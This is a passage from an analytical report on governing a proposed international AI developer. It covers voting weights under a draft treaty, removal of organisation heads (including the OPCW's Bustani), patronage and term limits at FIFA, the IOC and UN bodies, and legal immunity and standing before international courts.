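Even on major decisions, the result depends on which shares count. Companies could buy equity but would have no votes, and the draft treaty doesn't specify whether their shares would count toward the total. If they didn't, each share a company bought would raise the American percentage. If companies held 22 of the 100 points, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78, which is exactly two-thirds and enough to make major decisions alone. American companies could cause this by buying nearly all of the equity on offer to later members.

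The United States might hold a two-thirds majority from the start. The project would sell the 23 points in stages, and if unsold shares did not count, the United States would begin with 52 of 77 points, or 67.5 percent. It would lose this majority only as other governments bought shares.

The 10 points for countries in good standing raise a similar question. Forethought describes influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so countries that held some of these points without joining would presumably have no vote. The table shows how the American position changes if some points do not count.

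| Points that count | Total | US share | Further points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except those for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except those for later buyers | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' | 67 | 77.6% | None |

In Forethought's summary of the plan, major decisions also require the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine), which would make these differences much less important. The United States would then always need five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision, however small their shares. But the draft treaty omits this safeguard and mentions only the two-thirds of votes. A final treaty would need to restore it, or at least fix the total at 100 points whoever held them. The original Intelsat had a simpler protection, requiring American votes plus 12.5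 points from other members for important decisions, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

Small founders might also have trouble getting information, because only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board of governors. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 percent equally, each would have almost 2 percent and a seat. If they split it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would have well below 1 percent. It would then have a say on major decisions under the founders' rule but would not be present when the board discussed them.

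### Rules for removing the head

Forethought's draft names no executive head and has no rule for dismissing one. Drafts for bodies that would halt AI development are more specific. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce limits on AI training. Its council would have 15 members with one vote each. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the conference of all member states would elect the other ten for two-year terms.

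This council would appoint a director-general for four years, renewable once. Appointing or recalling the director-general would take a two-thirds majority, while most other decisions would take a simple majority. If all 15 members vote, a recall needs ten votes, so six members can block it. The council can also meet with only ten members present. If the two-thirds rule applied to those present, a recall at such a meeting would need seven votes, and four members could block it. Six members could also prevent the council from deciding anything by staying away.

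A director-general who kept six governments content would therefore be safe from dismissal even if the other nine wanted a change. Some of the six might value the director-general's independence, while others might have received a favour or dislike the likely successor.

The draft's emergency rules make this less worrying. The director-general could change the limits on training or research at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the council approved it. A divided council would therefore end the change by doing nothing, whereas it would have to act to remove the director-general.

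This rule works well for an agency that restricts AI, because an unnecessary research limit does little lasting harm in a month. It should not apply when a global AI developer trains or releases models, because the developer could finish a training run or publish model weights within 30 days, and the council's refusal would come too late.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much smaller council for a similar purpose. It would begin with only the United States and China and would act by consensus, so either country could block the recall of a director-general whom the other distrusted. But a government that failed to remove the director-general could still veto any decision of the technical body that the director-general runs. The two governments would also check compliance separately,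 so they would depend less on the director-general for information.

Governments overseeing a global AI developer would often find a veto over particular acts more useful than a power of dismissal, because they could use it in advance and without proving that anyone had behaved badly. But if each of many members had a veto, they would probably block nearly everything, which is why larger councils tend to rely on majorities.

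### The dismissal of José Bustani

In at least one troubling case, members of an international organization have removed its head mid-term. José Bustani, a Brazilian, was the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty banning those weapons. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, member states reappointed him by acclamation for a second term due to run until May 2005.

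By early 2002 the United States, which was paying 22 percent of the budget (Brugger 2002), wanted him removed. The State Department circulated a paper with 30 complaints about his leadership, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. In March the United States asked the council to call on him to resign. The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, which later reviewed the affair, records 17 votes in favour, five against and 18 abstentions. The motion failed because it needed two-thirds of all 41 council members, or 28 votes.

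The United States then called a special session of the conference, where every member state has a vote. On April 22, 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani, seven voted against and 43 abstained. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) explains that the motion needed only two-thirds of the members "present and voting", so abstentions did not count. The 48 votes were 87 percent of the 55 votes counted, but they came from fewer than half of the 98 delegations that voted or abstained, and from about a third of the 145 member states. The motion would have needed 97 votes under the council's rule, which treated an abstention much like a vote against.

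The treaty gave the conference the power to appoint a director-general but did not mention dismissal. Bustani argued before the tribunal that the conference therefore had no right to remove him, that "lack of confidence" was too vague a reason, and that the members had given in to political pressure. The OPCW replied that losing the members' confidence was reason enough because it endangered the organization. It also argued that the tribunal, which normally hears employment disputes, had no jurisdiction over a political decision.

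The tribunal ruled that a director-general was a staff member who could bring such a case. According to *Casenote*, a legal commentary, the tribunal set aside the decision to dismiss Bustani in its 2003 judgment. The ruling did not change who ran the OPCW. Bustani had asked for the decision to be annulled and for money, not for his job back, and the conference had appointed his successor in July 2002.

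It is hard to tell from this record whether Bustani was a bad manager or an independent official who had annoyed a powerful member. A speech published by the Acronym Institute and given at the special session quoted him refusing special treatment to the states that paid more than half of the budget. The speaker then produced a document that Bustani had allegedly given only to the United States, offering to appoint an American official if this would make the session unnecessary. If the document was genuine, the threat of dismissal was influencing his decisions before the vote.

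The case fits Lall's argument that formal rules offer little protection against powerful states. The council's high threshold did not help Bustani, because the United States could take the matter to a body with a lower one. A treaty for a global AI developer could prevent this by naming a single route to dismissal and stating whether abstentions count. It could also require specific charges and a hearing by an independent panel, ideally before the head has to leave, because a later award of damages would do little for members who had lost an honest director.

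Under Forethought's plan, an independent head of the AI project would be even easier to dismiss than Bustani was. In 2002, with seven states voting against dismissal, the United States needed at least 13 other governments to vote with it. If the AI project had an executive head, the list of major decisions would not include appointing or dismissing that person, so the United States could do both by itself. Other members would therefore have little reason to trust the head in a dispute with Washington.

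Making dismissal harder would protect independent heads, but also dishonest or reckless ones. The treaty could reduce this problem by letting the council stop an action more easily than it could remove a person. For example, a third of the members might be able to suspend a training run or a release for 30 days, while dismissal would need two-thirds of all members and proof of misconduct. A hostile minority could misuse suspensions to delay the work, so the treaty would have to limit how often members could repeat them. The council would still need a realistic way to replace the head, because a head who won over just enough electors could otherwise stay as long as the treaty allowed.

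## Self-perpetuating leadership in FIFA, the IOC and other bodies

A leader who needs only a limited number of votes can try to keep them by giving the voters things. Two sports bodies have a long public record of this problem. FIFA governs world football and owns the World Cup, and the International Olympic Committee (IOC) owns the Olympic Games. Both are private associations under Swiss law rather than treaty organizations. But each has a worldwide monopoly on something its members want, and in that respect they resemble a global AI developer more than most UN agencies do.

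### How development money becomes votes

FIFA earns most of its income from the World Cup. Its administration, which works under the president, proposes how much of this income to pass on to the 211 national football associations. A council chaired by the president considers the plan, and the Congress of all the associations approves it. The Congress also elects the president. Each association has one vote, so 106 votes are a majority if all of them vote.

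Small associations have the most to gain from this arrangement. Evertsz (2026) reports in *Curaçao Football Federation in line for $25 million under FIFA funding plan* that Curaçao's association would receive $25 million over four years under a plan from October 2026. The island has about 150,000 people, so this is more than $150 per resident. India's association would get the same amount, which is less than two cents per resident. Associations with few sponsors of their own also have more to fear from a president who might cut the payments.

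The payments have grown quickly under Gianni Infantino, who became president in 2016. At a meeting that FIFA (2026) described in June, Infantino reminded the associations that each had once received $1 million every four years and now received about $8 million. The council had agreed to add another 20 percent. The programme has paid associations and regional bodies $4.6 billion since 2016, according to *FIFA receives three presidential bids as Infantino faces challengers* (Gallagher, 2026). Infantino had no opponent in the elections of 2019 and 2023.

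In July 2026 Infantino made a much larger offer. He proposed a company, valued at about $20 billion, to run the commercial side of the World Cup and other tournaments, with private investors buying a minority stake. Each association could have received up to $40 million by 2030, including its regular funding, according to China Money Network's *Fifa's $20 Billion World Cup Plan* (2026). If Europe's 55 associations had voted against the plan, Infantino would have needed 106 of the other 156 votes. Even with all 54 African votes, he would have needed 52 more.

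The plan never reached a vote. Bernd Neuendorf, the president of the German association, complained that council members had learned about it from the media (Gallagher, 2026, *Infantino apology fails to quell FIFA leadership challenge*). Several confederations, the continental groupings of national associations, also objected. Infantino announced the plan on a Tuesday and withdrew it that Saturday (CBS News, 2026, *European soccer says it has lost confidence in FIFA chief Gianni Infantino*). UEFA, the European confederation, led the opposition. It could afford to turn down FIFA's money because it has its own income from competitions such as the Champions League.

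In September the presidents of UEFA and Concacaf, the North American and Caribbean confederation, proposed an extra $10 million for each association. Dunbar (2026), in *Infantino's opponents at FIFA call for $10M payments to federations*, describes this as a clear counter to the $20 million each that Infantino had offered to win support for the investment plan. In October FIFA's administration offered $25 million per association for 2027 to 2030, up from the $10 million it had originally planned, according to Gallagher (2026), in *FIFA Council meets as Infantino faces funding and governance scrutiny*.

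The 211 payments would cost about $5.3 billion of the programme's $6.35 billion. FIFA would keep $1.7 billion in hard reserves. Brown (2026), in *UEFA and Concacaf press FIFA over US$2bn funding proposal*, reports that the two confederation presidents had thought $2.3 billion a prudent reserve. Both sides were therefore using FIFA's own savings to compete for votes. The March 2027 Congress is due to both vote on the money and elect the president.

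It is harder to say whether this amounts to buying votes. Pyatnitskaya (2026), in *Infantino terrible*, calls it a system of "indirect bribery", but a bribe normally depends on how the recipient votes, and the $25 million would go to Infantino's opponents too. Equal payments probably help an incumbent less directly, because recipients credit the person in office and worry that a successor might be less generous. The administration may also have some room to favour friends when it approves projects and audits spending. FIFA has yet to settle the rules for approvals and audits under the new programme.

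The president of Mauritania's association defended Infantino by pointing to the development money and the larger World Cup. This defence is reasonable, since most associations are poor compared with Europe's, and voters in any democracy may re-elect a leader who redistributes in their favour. Its weakness is that the officials who run the associations cast the votes, while players, clubs and fans have none. After the investment plan collapsed, the European players' union made a similar complaint, objecting that FIFA could develop such plans without formally involving players, clubs or leagues (Brown, 2026, *FIFPRO Europe demands FIFA power shift after collapse of Infantino plan*).

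In December 2026 Infantino is still in office and faces two challengers, Philippe Diallo of France and Kohzo Tashima of Japan, if FIFA's electoral committee admits all three candidates. Winning on the first ballot would then require two-thirds of the votes, and winning on a later ballot a simple majority. The African, South American and Asian confederations have backed Infantino. If all their associations voted for him, he would have 54, 10 and 46 votes, or 110 in total, only four more than a simple majority. He cannot count on all of them, because ballots are secret and Japan will presumably vote for its own candidate. In August Infantino toured the Caribbean to seek support, although Concacaf's president had asked him not to come.

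### How FIFA's reforms lost their force

On May 27, 2015, Swiss police arrested seven football officials in Zurich at the request of American prosecutors, who had charged 14 people with racketeering, fraud and money laundering. Two days later, FIFA's Congress re-elected Sepp Blatter, president since 1998, by 133 votes to 73. He announced his resignation four days later, as the investigations widened. The prosecutors could act because FIFA's officials had no general immunity and had moved money through American banks. A treaty would probably protect the staff of a global AI developer from such arrests, at least for their official acts.

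In February 2016 FIFA's Congress adopted reforms meant to prevent a repetition. They limited presidents to three four-year terms and strengthened the committees that check candidates and investigate misconduct, but FIFA then weakened both the term limit and the committees.

- **The oversight committees.** In May 2016 the Congress let the council appoint and dismiss members of these committees for the next year. Domenico Scala, who chaired the audit and compliance committee, resigned in protest because the committees would now depend on the people they were supposed to check. FIFA replied that it needed to be able to fill posts and remove wrongdoers quickly.
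- **The governance chair.** Miguel Maduro, a Portuguese jurist and former advocate general at the EU's Court of Justice, chaired the committee that decided who could stand for the council. In March 2017 it barred Vitaly Mutko, a Russian deputy prime minister, because FIFA's rules required political neutrality. Two months later FIFA replaced Maduro, who had served for about a year. It also replaced the two heads of the ethics committee, who said that hundreds of cases were still open. Maduro later told a committee of the British parliament that FIFA's leaders had pressed him to let Mutko stand. FIFA called such exchanges normal.
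- **The term limit.** Infantino spent his first three years completing Blatter's term. In December 2022 the council ruled that these years did not count toward the limit. Infantino can therefore serve until 2031, which would make 15 years under a rule that appeared to allow 12.

The last ruling has some logic, since a limit counted in terms needs a rule for partial ones. The US Constitution counts any part of a predecessor's term that lasts more than two years. Under that rule, Infantino's first three years would have counted as a full term. FIFA left the question open and let a council chaired by Infantino decide it. A treaty could avoid the problem by counting years instead of terms and sending disputes to someone outside the organization.

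The council has a similar role in the current reforms. In September 2026 Infantino proposed asking the council to commission an independent review of how FIFA handles major projects (Brown, 2026, *Infantino opens door to FIFA governance reform after FFE backlash*). The German and Welsh associations objected that the proposal would change procedures but not FIFA's structure. In October the council set up a working group on governance. Debbie Hewitt, who chairs the English association, was still asking for the documents on the investment plan.

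FIFA's critics could force a vote of no confidence if 43 associations requested one, according to IANS's *Infantino Faces UEFA No-Confidence Threat After FIFA Scraps Deal* (2026). UEFA's 55 members could do this alone, but they make up only about a quarter of the Congress, so to win they would have to persuade associations that depend much more on FIFA's money.

### How the IOC chooses its own electors

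FIFA's president has to win over electors whom other people have chosen, whereas the IOC's members elect both the president and new members. The IOC has at most 115 members, who represent it in their countries and are not national delegates. An internal commission examines candidates for membership, the executive board proposes them, and the existing members vote. Over a long presidency, therefore, most of the electorate will have joined on the recommendation of a board that the president chairs.

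After a bribery scandal over the choice of Salt Lake City for the 2002 Winter Games, ten IOC members resigned or lost their seats. In 1999 the IOC limited its presidents to one term of eight years and a second of four. Juan Antonio Samaranch, the president at the time, served for 21 years, and his two successors served for 12 years each.

The limit came under pressure with the second of them, Thomas Bach. The members had re-elected him unopposed in 2021, by 93 votes to 1. In 2023 several members asked him to stay beyond 2025, which would have required a two-thirds vote to change the Olympic Charter. Bach declined in August 2024. The 2021 vote suggests that the members might have changed the Charter if he had agreed to stay.

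Kirsty Coventry, a former Olympic swimmer from Zimbabwe, succeeded Bach in June 2025. She had won in the first round with 49 of 97 votes, exactly the number needed. Press reports widely described her as Bach's preferred candidate, and he is now honorary president. The term limit made Bach leave office on time, but most of the voters who chose his successor had joined under him.

Under Coventry, the IOC abolished 12 of its commissions in October 2026, including those on human rights and gender equality, and replaced them with working groups, according to Xinhua's *国际奥委会撤销12个委员会 转向更灵活工作组模式* (2026). It kept 16 others, including the commissions for ethics, audit and the election of members. The IOC considers working groups with a fixed task more flexible. They may also be easier to dissolve when their advice is unwelcome, though the Charter already let the president choose most commission members.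 Xinhua's *IOC to choose host city for 2036 Summer Olympics in 2029* (2026) reports that ordinary members are also to have a greater role in choosing host cities, while the executive board draws up the shortlist.

### Long tenures in treaty organizations

Long tenures also occur outside sport. The table shows one long-serving head from each of eight organizations, all since 1960. WIPO is the UN's intellectual property agency, and the International Seabed Authority (ISA) licenses mining on the ocean floor outside national waters.

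| Organization | Long-serving head | Years in office | Limit today |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIFA | João Havelange | 24 | Three four-year terms |
| WIPO | Arpad Bogsch | 24 | Two six-year terms |
| IOC | Juan Antonio Samaranch | 21 | Eight years plus four |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Sigvard Eklund | 20 | None |
| Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | Edouard Saouma | 18 | Two four-year terms |
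| UNESCO | Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow | 13 | Two four-year terms |
| ISA | Satya Nandan | 12 | None |
| United Nations | António Guterres | 10 | Two five-year terms, by custom |

The FAO is the closest parallel to FIFA. Each member state has one vote, and most members are developing countries that receive its help. In 1976, Saouma's first year in office, the FAO created a programme of small technical projects that the director-general could approve without waiting for outside donors. Critics accused Saouma of using it to reward friendly governments. He won three six-year terms, and so did his successor, Jacques Diouf. Since members introduced the present limit, no director-general has served more than eight years.

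Two major funders put pressure on UNESCO's leadership by leaving. The United States left at the end of 1984 and Britain a year later, both complaining about politics and mismanagement under Director-General Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow. Their withdrawals cost UNESCO about 30 percent of its budget, which must have weakened M'Bow's position. He still sought a third term in 1987, but gave up after several ballots of the executive board. A global AI developer that earned its own revenue by selling access to its models would be much harder to pressure in this way.

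The incumbent lost the International Seabed Authority's (ISA) 2024 election for secretary-general. Michael Lodge, a British lawyer, had served two four-year terms and wanted a third, which the law of the sea treaty allows. Before the vote, the *New York Times* reported that the ambassador of Kiribati, which had nominated Lodge, had suggested to the rival candidate, Leticia Carvalho of Brazil, that she withdraw in exchange for a senior post at the ISA. Lodge denied any involvement. Carvalho stayed in the race and won by 79 votes to 34.

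This is encouraging, but Lodge had much less to give away than a FIFA president. No company had begun commercial mining under an ISA licence, so there were no royalties to share. Many governments also had strong opinions on whether mining should begin, and several thought Lodge was too close to the industry. An incumbent is probably easier to beat when electors care about a policy and receive little money from the organization. If mining becomes very profitable, ISA incumbents could become harder to beat, as FIFA's are.

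### Choosing a UN secretary-general

The UN secretary-general has almost no influence over the electorate. The General Assembly appoints the secretary-general on the recommendation of the Security Council, where a candidate needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members. A secretary-general who wants a second term therefore has to avoid offending any of the five, and cannot win by pleasing a hundred small states. In 1996, 14 members of the Security Council supported a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, but the United States vetoed it.

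Campaigners and some former leaders have proposed a single term for the UN secretary-general, usually of seven years. A secretary-general who could not be reappointed would have less reason to keep quiet about a permanent member's conduct. The reform would not require amending the UN Charter, which sets no term. The current practice of five years, renewable once, goes back to a General Assembly resolution of 1946.

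A head limited to a single term might still want another job afterwards, which could influence their decisions. Two of the candidates to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general currently run international organizations (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026). Rafael Grossi heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Rebeca Grynspan heads the UN's trade and development body. Grossi's inspectors report on nuclear programmes of close interest to the Security Council's permanent members, any of which can veto his candidacy. A treaty for a global AI developer might therefore bar the developer's head from certain jobs for some years after leaving, including jobs with member governments and contractors.

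The 2026 selection also shows how giving several states a veto can delay a decision. Guterres leaves on December 31, and ten informal ballots have produced no successor. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that in the latest ballot, on November 30, Grynspan had 11 votes in favour and four against, including two from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight in favour and five against, with only one permanent member opposed. The UN has not announced what will happen if the year ends without a decision, and some diplomats expect a senior official to act as caretaker.

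A treaty should settle in advance who leads if members cannot agree on a new head. If the old head stays until they agree, a few friendly governments can keep that person in office by blocking every successor. If a deputy takes over instead, the head's allies gain nothing from a deadlock, unless the head chose the deputy. The UN could probably manage with a caretaker for some months, but an AI developer in the middle of a dangerous project might not, so its treaty would have to limit what a caretaker could approve.

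### What a global AI developer's head could offer

Leaders in these cases seem to stay in office more easily when they control benefits that electors want, influence who the electors are, or influence the body that investigates misconduct. FIFA's president controls such benefits and, after 2016, gained much influence over the investigating body. The IOC's president has considerable influence over who the electors are. This comparison rests on a handful of organizations, and a long tenure is weak evidence of any of these conditions. Sigvard Eklund, for example, led the International Atomic Energy Agency for 20 years without a comparable scandal.

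A global AI developer would almost certainly meet the first condition. It could offer access to better models, computing power, a data centre or a share of profits. Giving one more country access might cost the developer little and be worth a great deal to that country's government. Access is also easier to adjust than a football grant, because the developer could quietly give one country a newer model or faster service and withdraw either within minutes. FIFA announces what each association may receive, but an AI developer might keep its terms of access secret for security reasons.

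Even the openly shared profits could exceed FIFA's payments. Suppose Forethought's project distributed $100 billion in profits a year to its owners, and 150 countries were in good standing. Those countries would hold a 10 percent stake, and half of the profits from it would be divided equally, giving each country about $33 million a year from that half alone. FIFA's latest plan would pay each association about $6 million a year. A fixed formula like this is safer than a fund for projects because it leaves the head little discretion over the amounts. The remaining risk is in deciding which countries are in good standing.

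These countries would presumably have no vote, so the head could not build a majority from small recipients, as a FIFA president can, and would mainly have to satisfy the United States. Favours would matter more on major decisions, because the United States would need extra votes and could seek them by offering the smaller founders better access or more contracts. Outsiders would probably ask for equal voting, which would make the problem more like FIFA's.

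A small council might be even easier to satisfy. FIFA's president needs the support of 106 associations. If a global AI developer copied the recall rule drafted for the International Superintelligence Agency, its head could stay in office for a full term by keeping six governments satisfied, and six deals would be easier to hide than 106.

The designs cover the other two conditions in less detail. A head who could influence which countries joined the council, or stayed in good standing, would have some control over the electorate. CFG's Mission Alignment Board, whose members would propose their own successors, partly resembles the IOC in this respect. Maduro's removal suggests that a body outside the council should appoint misconduct investigators to long, fixed terms. Rules like these would not help much against a head who used the AI itself to stay in power.

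Patronage also works best when every elector depends on the organization. UEFA could resist FIFA's president partly because it had its own competitions and income. A monopoly on frontier AI would remove this independence for nearly all members. The treaty could restore some of it by guaranteeing each member a minimum level of access that neither the head nor a simple majority could reduce. It could also forbid new distributions in the year before an election. A similar rule at FIFA would have prevented the vote on $6.35 billion at its electoral Congress.

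### The value of experience

Limits on tenure have a drawback, because a new head knows less than an experienced one. At a global AI developer, a newcomer might depend on the staff for too long. Long projects also suffer when each new leader wants a new strategy. Governments may sometimes re-elect a head simply because the person is good at the job.

Experience can also help a leader stay independent. Mohamed ElBaradei had worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency for 13 years before he became its director-general in 1997. In early 2003 he told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which contradicted the American case for war. The United States later opposed a third term for him, but it found little support and dropped its opposition in 2005. A strict two-term limit would have removed him that year. His case suggests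 that a respected incumbent can sometimes survive a powerful member's opposition, although the United States did succeed in removing José Bustani as head of the chemical weapons organization.

A single long term would preserve some of this experience and remove the temptation to campaign for re-election. But it would remove the electors' easiest sanction, which is to refuse a second term. That is a bigger loss at an AI developer than at the UN, because a bad secretary-general usually has little power to do harm. Two shorter terms would keep both the sanction and the temptation. Seven years without review looks too long for someone who runs the world's only frontier AI project.

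The speed of AI development makes any term limit less effective. FIFA's rule allows 12 years, and even a single four-year term is long enough for at least 16 of the waits that Amodei proposes. A head could make all the irreversible decisions before the first re-election. Term limits would still be worth having, since they have few drawbacks and make it harder for a head to build a following among the electors. But members would also need stricter limits, from the first day, on what a head can decide alone and what the head can give to the governments that vote.

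## International courts: who can sue and what a judge can order

Limits on what an organization's head may do have little effect unless someone can enforce them. In a national system, a court usually does. A claim against an international organization must pass several stages before it changes anything. The court needs jurisdiction, the power to hear that kind of case against that defendant, and the claimant needs standing, the right to bring it. The judges then decide how closely to examine the organization's conduct and what they can order. Finally, the organization has to comply. Many of the best-known claims failed for lack of jurisdiction or standing, so no judge ruled on what the organization had done.

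### Immunity in national courts

Immunity keeps any one member's judges from controlling a shared organization, but it may leave people with a genuine grievance nowhere to take it.

In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights tried to reconcile immunity with the right to a court. Waite and Kennedy were British programmers who had worked at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt since 1977 through outside companies. When their contracts ended in 1990, they sued the Agency in Germany, arguing that German law on temporary workers had made them its employees. The Agency claimed immunity. Its rules required its council to waive immunity if claiming it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the Agency's interests. The council refused, and the German courts dismissed the case.

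The Strasbourg judges asked whether the two men had other reasonable means of protecting their rights. *Beer and Regan v Germany* (2016), a commentary on this case and a parallel one, calls this an "alternative means test". The men could have tried the Agency's appeals board or sued the companies that had supplied them to the Agency, so the judges ruled for Germany. The test gives organizations a reason to set up decent internal remedies. In 2009 Belgium's highest court let a former employee sue the Western European Union, a defence organization, because its appeals board was not independent enough.

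The test has helped people who never worked for the organization much less. In October 2010 UN peacekeepers from Nepal brought cholera to Haiti, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN had agreed with Haiti to set up a claims commission but never did, and in 2013 it declared the victims' claims "not receivable". The victims sued in New York. They argued that the convention giving the UN immunity also requires it to offer another way of settling private claims, and that it could not claim immunity without doing so. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the UN's immunity did not depend on meeting that obligation.

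Relatives of the men and boys murdered at Srebrenica in 1995 also failed when they sued the UN, whose Dutch peacekeepers were supposed to protect the area. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the UN's immunity in 2012. The European Court of Human Rights agreed a year later, even though the relatives had no other remedy against the UN. But in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands liable for 10 percent of the losses of some 350 victims' families, because the judges put the victims' chance of survival at 10 percent if the peacekeepers had let them stay in the Dutch compound. Suing a member state is therefore one way around immunity. It would be less useful against a global AI developer that ran its models with its own staff, because no member's soldiers or officials would have done the harmful act.

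### Jam v. International Finance Corporation

In the United States, the Supreme Court narrowed immunity, but the claimants still lost. According to Lawfare, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank Group, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. The loan required the plant's owner to follow an environmental plan. Local farmers and fishers sued the IFC in Washington for failing to enforce the plan.

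Until 2019, American courts treated international organizations as almost completely immune from suit. In February of that year the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to one, that they have only the immunity of foreign governments, which can be sued over commercial activity in the United States (SCOTUSblog, *Jam v. International Finance Corp*). The case went back to the lower courts, and the D.C. Circuit ended it in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021). The court found that the core of the complaint lay in India, where the plant operated and the damage occurred. The IFC had approved the loan in Washington, but paying it out would not have been wrongful if the plant had harmed nobody. After the district court had earlier ruled the same way, EJIL: Talk!'s *Jam v IFC before the D.C. District Court* predicted that the Supreme Court's decision would not let through even a trickle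 of claims.

A global AI developer with American data centres would be somewhat more exposed to lawsuits than the IFC, because it would run the harmful system itself instead of lending money to someone who did. A judge might well decide that the core of the case was what happened on its American servers. But if a foreign hospital or police force had acted on the model's output, the developer could argue that the core of the case was abroad, as in the IFC's case.

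Member states could also grant wider immunity by treaty. Victims of the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 and their relatives sued UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, in New York. Stempel's *US judge dismisses lawsuit accusing UN agency aiding Hamas attack Israel* (2025) reports that the Biden administration had supported UNRWA's immunity, but the Trump administration told the court in April 2025 that the defendants "must answer these allegations in American courts". The judge still dismissed the case, holding that the UN's immunity convention prevails over the narrower American rule, according to Debevoise's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025). The claimants have appealed.

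The US president can withdraw immunity that rests only on the American statute, which would give Washington another way to pressure the developer. Treaty immunity would protect the developer from that pressure but could leave victims without a court. The Space Agency's duty to waive immunity is a reasonable compromise, except that the Agency's own council decides when the duty applies. For an AI developer, an independent panel should make that decision.

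### The European Union's courts

Immunity does less harm if the organization has a court of its own. The EU has two, the General Court and, above it, the Court of Justice. In judicial review, they can annul a decision if the institution had no authority to make it, broke the treaties or an essential procedure, or misused its power. A claimant normally has two months to file. If an institution wrongly fails to act, a claimant can call on it to act and then sue if it has not responded within two months. Claimants can also seek damages, but they must prove that a sufficiently serious breach of a rule protecting individuals directly caused their loss.

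Member states can seek annulment of almost any binding EU act. A private person can challenge a decision addressed to them, but must usually show that any other act concerns them "directly and individually". The Court of Justice explained this phrase in 1963, when Plaumann, a German importer of clementines, challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower an import duty. The Court said that a decision concerns someone individually only if it affects them because of qualities or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else, much as if it had named them. Anyone could start importing clementines, so Plaumann lost. Since 2009, this test has not applied to some general rules that take effect without further measures, but it still applies to EU legislation.

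Under the Plaumann test, the more people a decision hurts, the harder it is for any of them to show that it singles them out. Families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji argued that the EU's emissions targets were too weak, but in 2021 the Court of Justice dismissed their case because climate change affects everybody in one way or another. A person harmed by a model with a billion users would face the same objection.

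The test keeps the courts from having to hear a challenge from every dissatisfied citizen. People who fail it can still challenge an EU rule indirectly. When a national authority applies the rule to them, they can go to a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice whether the rule is valid.

Member states' right to sue may be the more useful part of the EU system for an AI treaty. Under Forethought's plan, the United States could outvote all the other founders on ordinary decisions. A right to sue would at least let Japan or Germany contest a decision that broke the treaty, however few votes they had.

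### Kadi and secret evidence

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets to carry out the UN's decision, and nobody showed him the evidence. He could not sue the Security Council, so he challenged the EU regulation. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled it as far as it concerned him, because he had been given no chance to answer the accusations. The judges reviewed only the EU regulation, not the UN's decision. They kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could fix its procedure.

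The Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of the UN committee's reasons and kept his assets frozen. He sued again, and in 2013 the Court of Justice ruled on how courts should handle secret evidence. The authorities must support at least one of their reasons with solid facts. If they think evidence is too sensitive for the claimant to see, they must still show it to the judges, who decide whether the secrecy is justified. The judges may then give the claimant a summary, and they decide how much weight to give evidence that the claimant could not contest. If the authorities won't show the judges either, the court decides on the remaining material. The EU institutions had only the committee's summary, so Kadi won. The UN had already taken him off the list in 2012, after 11 years.

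This procedure would suit an AI developer, which might have good reason to hide how a model could help someone make a weapon. A developer that refused to show the judges its test results could not rely on them. But Kadi could sue only because the UN needed the EU to freeze his money. A developer could cut off a customer's access to its models without a government's help, so there might be no national or European measure to challenge.

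### The Seabed Disputes Chamber

The Seabed Disputes Chamber is probably the closest existing model for a court over an AI monopoly. Its 11 judges, who belong to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg, hear cases against the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining. Under Article 187 of the Law of the Sea Convention, member states can sue the Authority for violating the Convention or for exceeding or misusing its powers. A company can sue if it has a contract with the Authority, and sometimes if it has applied for one. Fishing communities, environmental groups and states outside the Convention cannot sue.

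Under Article 189, the Chamber has no jurisdiction over the Authority's use of its discretionary powers and may "in no case" "substitute its discretion for that of the Authority". It also cannot strike down the Authority's regulations. But it can decide whether the Authority breached a contract or the Convention by applying a rule to a claimant, whether the Authority exceeded or misused its powers, and whether it owes damages.

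The Convention took effect in 1994, but nobody brought such a dispute to the Chamber until June 2026. The claimants were Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and a Tongan company, both subsidiaries of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. Another subsidiary had applied for American permits to mine many of the areas that the claimants' contracts with the Authority cover, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The United States has never joined the Convention. The Authority began an inquiry into whether its contractors were meeting their obligations.

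According to ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the Authority questioned all 21 contractors and then picked out two for "specific attention". NORI asked what legal basis the questions had and what procedure the Authority would follow. The chair of the responsible commission replied that the commission was not in session and that she could not answer for it. NORI sued on June 5 and asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry.

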